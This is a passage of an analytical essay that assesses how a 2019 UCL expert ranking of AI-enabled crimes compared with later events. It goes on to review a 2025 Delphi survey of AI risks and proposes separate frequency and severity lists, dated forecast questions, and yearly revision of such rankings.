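Two of the high tier's failures, large-scale blackmail and the disruption of AI-controlled systems, fit this explanation. Delegates thought both would be hard to stop but rated them lower for achievability. The achievability ratings alone were also a far better predictor of which threats arrived than the tiers were.

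Even so, the formula explains little of the low overall score. Moving both crimes to the medium tier would raise the score only to 0.07. The mistakenly high rank of driverless vehicles came from the delegates' achievability ratings, not from the formula.

### Broad and narrow categories

Predictions about broad categories, such as the disruption of AI-controlled systems, are more likely to come true than predictions about narrow ones, such as burglar bots. Impersonation was also a broad category, covering both fraud and political fakes. But it would still have been the delegates' best prediction if it had covered only fraud, because impersonation for fraud is widespread.

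The wording of a category can also affect how likely it seems. *Support Theory* (1994) reports experiments in which people judged an event more likely when its description spelled out the different ways it could happen. Later experiments found that atypical examples made an event seem less likely. The delegates' main example of forgery was paintings, and they may have given too little thought to songs and books. The paper on their ranking doesn't include fake nudes among its examples of impersonation, which may be partly why nobody saw them as a separate problem.

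Breadth does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. If it were, the broadest crimes should have become the most common. Disrupting AI-controlled systems is one of the broadest crimes on the list, yet the known cases are isolated, and fake reviews became widespread despite being a narrow category.

### Expectations about technology

Four of the five crimes without a documented case need a machine that moves. In early 2019, many carmakers and technology companies were racing to build driverless cars, which made large fleets seem close. But Brundage and colleagues had written a year earlier that much of robotics was advancing slowly, and the UCL organisers themselves considered AI "better suited to participate in a bank fraud than a pub brawl".

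The delegates' optimism about robots explains less of the low score than one might expect. The score is still only 0.07 without the four crimes involving robots. Only one of those four was in the high tier, so leaving them all out removes some correct predictions along with the error.

Cheap general-purpose models were a bigger surprise. The organisers' briefing described most AI as separate systems for specific tasks, with a single system that could do many kinds of work still a distant prospect. Each crime therefore seemed to need its own engineering. Hackers would use software that learned by trial and error to probe computers, and blackmailers would have to combine several techniques. After 2022, one chatbot could write a phishing email, a fake review and parts of a malicious program.

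The first attackers to use large language models needed little engineering of their own. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that they used ordinary chatbots instead of building autonomous hacking agents.

General-purpose models help explain why fake reviews and forged books spread. They do not explain why large-scale blackmail did not appear, since they removed much of the technical difficulty that had worried the delegates. They also do not explain why the rankings omitted fake sexual images, which people were already making with specialised face-swapping software before the workshop.

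### The delegates and their discussions

The choice of experts affects a ranking. Academics and industry respondents disagreed sharply about biometric spoofing in Mirsky's survey, and Rao and colleagues found that developers paid much less attention to malicious use than researchers did. Neither comparison shows that one group generally predicts better.

None of the organisations named in the UCL paper works mainly with victims of stalking or sexual abuse, although the National Crime Agency investigates child abuse. A specialist in such cases might have proposed an entry for fake sexual images or questioned the belief that personal abuse could not be carried out at scale. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol did list sexual images of minors, but they met a year later, after Deeptrace had published its count of pornographic deepfakes. Their better coverage could be due to newer evidence as much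 as to different participants.

Delegates expected only small crimes from tricking face recognition, and a lack of expertise does not explain why. One delegate worked for the face-verification company iProov, and three of the paper's four authors also wrote a 2019 study of ways to fool face-based identity checks.

Group discussion could also have caused errors, since a confident or senior speaker can sway the others. Delphi studies are designed to avoid this by surveying experts anonymously over several rounds and letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi with ordinary group discussion. Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would still do better in at least five of the six studies without ties about one time in nine,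 so this is only modest evidence that Delphi is better.

The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. The UCL exercise also had some structure, because its six groups worked independently and the organisers averaged their ratings. Nobody recorded what each delegate would have said alone, so there is no way to measure the effect of discussion. Discussion probably did not distort the very top of the ranking, since Mirsky's respondents, who answered a questionnaire, agreed with it about impersonation and tailored phishing.

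### Missing dates and probabilities

A rating such as "highly achievable" can be misunderstood, especially if it has no timeframe. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from 1961 to show how vague language can mislead. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their written advice to President Kennedy said that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

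Friedman and his co-authors also measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are vague. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events and scored each by its squared error. A forecast of 60% for an event that happens is off by 0.4, so it scores 0.16. They then rounded every forecast to one of three levels, equivalent to low, medium and high, which increased the error by 11.8% on average. For the best forecasters the average increase was 236%, though a few extreme results inflated that figure and the median was 55%.

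These forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average. The loss may be smaller for forecasts fifteen years ahead, where even good forecasters know too little to tell a 60% chance from a 70% one.

Giving the UCL delegates a date to forecast for might have helped them more than asking for finer probabilities. They seem to have had different dates in mind for different crimes. If the organisers had asked for the chance of ten attacks using driverless cars by the end of 2026, delegates would have had to consider how many such cars there would be by then and why attackers would want them. Finer categories alone would not have solved the problem, since the ranking's eight levels did hardly better than its three tiers.

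Missing dates do not explain the low rank of fake reviews. Delegates had to judge how much total damage the crime would do, but they did not have to guess when it would become possible, because people were already writing fake reviews by hand.

### What the delegates could have known

Errors look easier to avoid once the outcome is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports an experiment in which people read about unfamiliar events and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%.

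Across all the events, learning an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, and people were largely unaware of the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online collection of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

The delegates can fairly be judged only on evidence from before the workshop ended in February 2019. That excludes the first known voice-cloning fraud, in March, and Deeptrace's count, in September.

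| Error | Evidence by February 2019 | Could delegates have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| No entry for fake sexual images | More than a year of news about face-swapped pornography | Yes |
| Driverless vehicles in the high tier | Ordinary cars were easy to get, and attackers would have to override safety systems in driverless ones | Probably |
| Large-scale blackmail in the high tier | Criminals were already sending cheap bluffs that required no search for secrets | Partly |
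| Disrupting AI-controlled systems in the high tier | Delegates themselves thought that attackers would usually need inside knowledge or access | Partly |
| Fake reviews in the low tier | People were already writing them by hand | Yes as a forecast of frequency, but their harm is still uncertain |
| Forgery in last place | Software could imitate painting styles, but convincing AI-made songs and books were years away | Hardly |

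The clearest avoidable error is the missing entry for fake sexual images. The organisers could also have added a comment about it during the eighteen months before they published the ranking. The verdict on driverless vehicles is less certain, because hindsight makes it easy to pick out the right evidence and forget the rest. In 2019 the delegates also had to weigh carmakers' confident plans and a recent series of deadly vehicle attacks.

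### Threats that warnings might have prevented

Before crediting a warning with preventing a threat, one would want to find a countermeasure that followed the warning and some sign that the countermeasure stopped or discouraged attackers.

Driverless cars are few and ordinary cars are easy to get, which is enough to explain the absence of attacks with driverless vehicles. Delegates expected street barriers to work against such attacks, but barriers also stop ordinary cars, and attacks with ordinary cars have continued, so barriers cannot explain why driverless attacks in particular are missing. Robotaxi companies' cameras and remote controls might discourage an attacker, but they also serve everyday purposes, and no failed attempt is publicly known.

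There is also no obvious countermeasure that explains why the other crimes have no documented cases. A letterbox cage would easily keep out burglar bots, but there is no sign that households bought cages because they feared robots. Military secrecy makes it harder to rule out a successful defence against the theft of military robots.

Countermeasures are more likely to have made a difference with software. OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2 may have delayed some machine-written propaganda. The chatbot safeguards that frustrated members of underground forums probably hindered some amateur hackers, although attackers still came to use AI repeatedly in cyberattacks.

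Warnings may also have reduced crimes that became common anyway, for example if banks stopped accepting voices as proof of identity. Impersonation would then have been a greater threat than the recorded cases suggest, but the delegates' score would not improve, because impersonation already has the highest code for extent.

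## What the record implies for ranking threats now

In late 2025 a large expert panel rated AI risks with a date and probabilities, which fixed two of the main faults of the UCL exercise. Other faults remain. Fraud, one of the most common misuses on record, is outside the panel's top five. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether a ranking should measure how often a harm occurs or how bad it could become.

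### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. Three of the 24 risks in the survey concern deliberate misuse: disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The others range from discrimination to environmental damage.

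For each risk in their own field, experts estimated the probability that it would cause each of five levels of harm within five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and another assuming that they took practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

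| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Only the "weapons and cyberattacks" category is purely about misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could do mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems, and "false information" means errors that AI spreads unintentionally. The order within the top five means little, because the averages are almost equal.

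All the experts, whatever their field, also picked the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), deliberate disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by concern, and fraud was in neither top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out more to them, or that experts worried about things the severity scale did not capture.

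The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also warns that its probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than the best forecasters do. The paper still argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, a level that 18 of the 24 risks reached under business as usual. The two frameworks it cites come from dam safety, where engineers can study dams that have failed, and an average of opinions about unprecedented events is much weaker grounds for the same rule.

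### Faults repaired and faults that remain

Everyone on the Delphi panel had the same end date in mind, whereas the UCL delegates seem to have imagined different dates for different crimes. The Delphi experts could also rate every risk as severe, which the UCL grid did not allow. Their anonymity limited the influence of confident speakers. At least 34 experts rated each risk, compared with at most six groups at UCL.

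The UCL delegates rated achievability separately, and that rating was their best predictor. The Delphi study has no separate achievability rating. Its ratings combine likelihood with harm, so a reader cannot tell whether experts put fraud below the top five because they expected few cases or because they expected modest harm.

Two risks with the same average severity score can also have very different expected losses. Suppose one risk has all 100 of its points on level 3, and another has 50 each on levels 1 and 5. Both average 3. If level 1 stands for a loss of almost nothing, level 3 for $10 million and level 5 for $100 billion, the expected losses are $10 million and about $50 billion.

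The scale has a gap into which fraud losses could easily fall. "Severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, because the team raised the upper threshold after a pilot. One expert asked where to put losses in between. If AI played a part in 12% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, the share that Gallup found for scams, five years at that rate would cost Americans $12.5 billion. Another expert wrote that AI scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", a figure that is not on the scale. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by one of the study's authors, extends "severe" to $100 billion.

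The categories are still very broad. The fraud category also includes blackmail, plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, while child sexual abuse material comes under "exposure to toxic content". Fake sexual images, the clearest omission from the UCL list, therefore still have no rating of their own. The scale covers ten areas of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, but not psychological suffering.

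### Harmful crimes that are easy to stop

The UCL organisers advised paying particular attention to crimes that would be very harmful but easy to defeat. Going by the delegates' descriptions, this advice favours crimes using driverless vehicles or attack drones, and there is no confirmed case of either. It gives less priority to impersonation and tailored phishing, which the delegates considered hard to stop and which became widespread.

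The advice leaves out how likely a crime is. Suppose a government can spend $1 million on barriers that would halve the damage from an attack with a driverless vehicle. The attack would cost $500 million and has a 1% chance of happening within five years, so the barriers would save an expected $2.5 million ($500 million × 1% × ½). Suppose the same money, spent on payment checks, would prevent only 2% of a fraud that is certain to cost $500 million over the same period. The checks would save $10 million, four times as much, although the fraud is far harder to stop. The barriers would save more only if the chance of an attack were above 4%.

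But barriers also stop ordinary cars. If there is a further 5% chance of an equally damaging attack with an ordinary car at the same places, the barriers save $15 million and beat the payment checks. The UCL advice would then have led to a sensible purchase for the wrong reason. Defences that work only against driverless cars, such as a system for disabling a hijacked fleet, would have prevented no known attack so far.

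It therefore makes more sense to compare countermeasures than threats, and to credit each countermeasure with everything it is likely to prevent. How easily a threat can be defeated still matters, especially when the harm is already common. One company could stop the Grok images, so the UCL advice would have worked well for them if the list had included that crime.

The Delphi study offers little help with such budgets, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which countermeasures would work or what they would cost. The nearest substitute is to compare the two scenarios: with countermeasures, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe was 58% lower for competitive dynamics and 43% lower for weapons and cyberattacks. However, the survey did not specify the countermeasures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

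### Common harms and rare catastrophes

People who want incident records to guide priorities can point out that common harms already have victims. Surveys suggest that AI-assisted scams and sexual deepfakes of children each have more than a million victims a year. Work on common harms is also easier to evaluate. A bank can see within months whether delaying suspicious transfers reduces losses, but a government may never learn whether its preparations for an AI-assisted epidemic made a difference. Experts also have a poor record with threats they have only imagined. Five of the twenty crimes in the UCL ranking still have no documented case.

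Thompson notes, though, that most harm from AI goes unreported. A government that relied only on the incident databases would therefore spend a lot on frauds that make the news and very little on stalking.

The case for concentrating on catastrophes starts from the fact that several years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose experts are right that some disaster has a 10% chance of happening in five years. If the risk is constant, that is about 2.1% a year, and the chance of seven years without the disaster is 0.979⁷, or 86%. Seven years without it are therefore almost as likely as they would be if there were no danger at all. Even with a risk of 35% a year, seven years would pass without the disaster about one time in twenty. If AI is becoming more capable, the early years are even weaker evidence about the later ones.

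The possible scale of harm strengthens this case. If an attack that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but a record of only a few years would probably show none. Some defences, such as checks on synthetic DNA orders, must also be in place before the first attack. The UCL ranking's low score does not weaken this argument, because the score measures how common crimes became and cannot test the odds of a rare disaster.

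However, the same arithmetic would make almost any fear impossible to refute, including the fear of burglar robots, which also have no recorded incidents. Anyone seeking funding to counter a threat without incidents should therefore offer other evidence, such as a test, a near miss or a smaller attack of the same kind. Such evidence exists for biological weapons, although tests of AI models have given mixed results. It justifies precautions and further trials but does not support a precise probability.

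### Separate lists for frequency and severity

The two arguments concern different quantities, and a single ranking has to trade one against the other without showing how. Two lists avoid this.

| | Frequency list | Severity list |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many people did this harm last year, and how much did they lose? | How likely is an event above a fixed size by a fixed date? |
| Evidence | Surveys, police and hotline figures | Dated forecasts, tests of AI models, near misses |
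| Likely entries near the top | Fraud, fake sexual images | Biological weapons, attacks on essential services |
| Reason to change the order | New yearly figures | New test results or a first serious attack |

A threat can appear on both the frequency list and the severity list. Cyberattacks belong on the first because they are routinely used for extortion, and on the second because one attack could cut off power or water. Fake reviews might move up the frequency list but stay near the bottom of the severity list.

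When it divides the money, a government with separate lists still has to decide how much certain harm it will accept to reduce a small chance of disaster. But it has to make that choice openly, and critics can dispute the choice without disputing the evidence. The MIT group that ran the Delphi study already tracks incidents separately from its experts' priorities, so it could publish two such lists fairly easily.

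### Dated questions and equal categories

Organisers could use questions such as "Will the FBI attribute more than $3 billion of losses in 2028 to complaints with an AI label?" for the frequency list. The answer will come from a published report if the FBI keeps the label. After a few dozen such questions, organisers would know whose judgement deserves more weight.

Forecasters need intermediate questions about catastrophes, because a forecast of a rare disaster will almost never be tested. One example is "Will a controlled trial by the end of 2028 find that AI at least doubles novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks?" A yes would be a reason to raise the estimated risk of an attack, though it would not show that one was coming.

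In a 2025 study with a similar design, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to take until at least 2030 to do so, but testing indicated that a model had already done it by April 2025. This forecast was too late, unlike the early forecasts of AI hacking and political deepfakes, which were too early. The error came to light quickly because the question named a particular test.

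Forecasts also need a common definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the figures from their own Delphi panel. But one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths and the Delphi study at one million, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is real disagreement.

Each entry on a list should name a method, a target and a harm. The Delphi category for fraud could become four entries: cloned voices used to defraud families, false payment requests to companies, sexual images of acquaintances, and academic plagiarism. Police, banks, app stores and universities would then know which rating concerned them.

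Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad to spare the experts work. An expert who rated all 24 risks would have had to answer 720 items, because each risk had 30: two severity scenarios, 14 ratings of how vulnerable and responsible seven kinds of actor were, and 14 ratings of economic sectors. A panel that asked only about likelihood and harm could cover many more threats for the same effort.

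### Risk with and without AI

Slattery's (2026) *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the Delphi study. In a comment on that post, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, experts may be blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it. The study has no baseline for checking this.

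Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built such a baseline for one field in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, first with little or no AI and then with AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 in damage per success. They cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises the number of criminals to 120, the attempts per criminal to 15, the success rate to 6% and the damage per success to $220,000, the total more than doubles to nearly $24 million, even though no single factor rises by more than half.

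Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team used language models in place of the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The estimates link each factor to AI systems' scores on two hacking tests, so the team can update the risk when the scores rise. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage.

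Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success. The simulated experts were often more conservative and also more certain, which is a problem if they were wrong. The method is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. For example, two experts who give different totals can find out that they agree about success rates and differ only about how many criminals will try.

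Starting from the number of attacks with ordinary cars would also have helped in 2019, because experts would have had to estimate how many more people would carry out attacks, or how many more would die in each attack, once driverless cars were available.

A ranking should also be compared with an alternative prediction. For the frequency list, the obvious choice is last year's order. If a panel does not predict better than that after several years, its organisers should use last year's order and save the experts' time for the severity list.

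### Victims' representatives and yearly revision

To join the Delphi panel, people needed at least two years in an AI-related research, policy or safety role, or three substantial contributions to the study of AI risk. An analyst with twenty years at a child-protection hotline might not qualify. Organisers of a panel that lists misuse threats should reserve places for people who work with victims of stalking, sexual abuse and fraud, since these people may notice threats that others leave out.

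Surveys of the public can also reveal harms missing from a ranking. In *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, which uses survey answers from mid-2024, 52% of Australians thought people commonly used AI to track someone's location. About 45% thought the same of malicious fake reviews and of pornography using celebrities' likenesses without consent, each asked about separately. The UCL delegates had ranked stalking and fake reviews low, and their list had no entry for the pornography. But beliefs are a poor measure of frequency. There is little evidence that AI tracking is common, and between 18% and 32% of respondents gave no opinion on how common a given misuse was. Victims and the public are more useful for deciding which harms to list, and how much each one hurts, than for counting cases.

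Revising the rankings every year would catch many of the remaining omissions. For example, a second UCL round in early 2020 could have used Deeptrace's count to add pornographic deepfakes. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that organisations' response to AI must now be "continuous and constant".

The Delphi ratings are a year old, and reports of attacks in which AI does some of the work have multiplied since. A new round could show whether experts still put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. But yearly rounds could lead panels to give too much weight to recent news, as the UCL delegates partly did. To limit this, organisers could keep the wording of old questions, score the previous year's forecasts before collecting new ones, and require a written reason for every large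 change.
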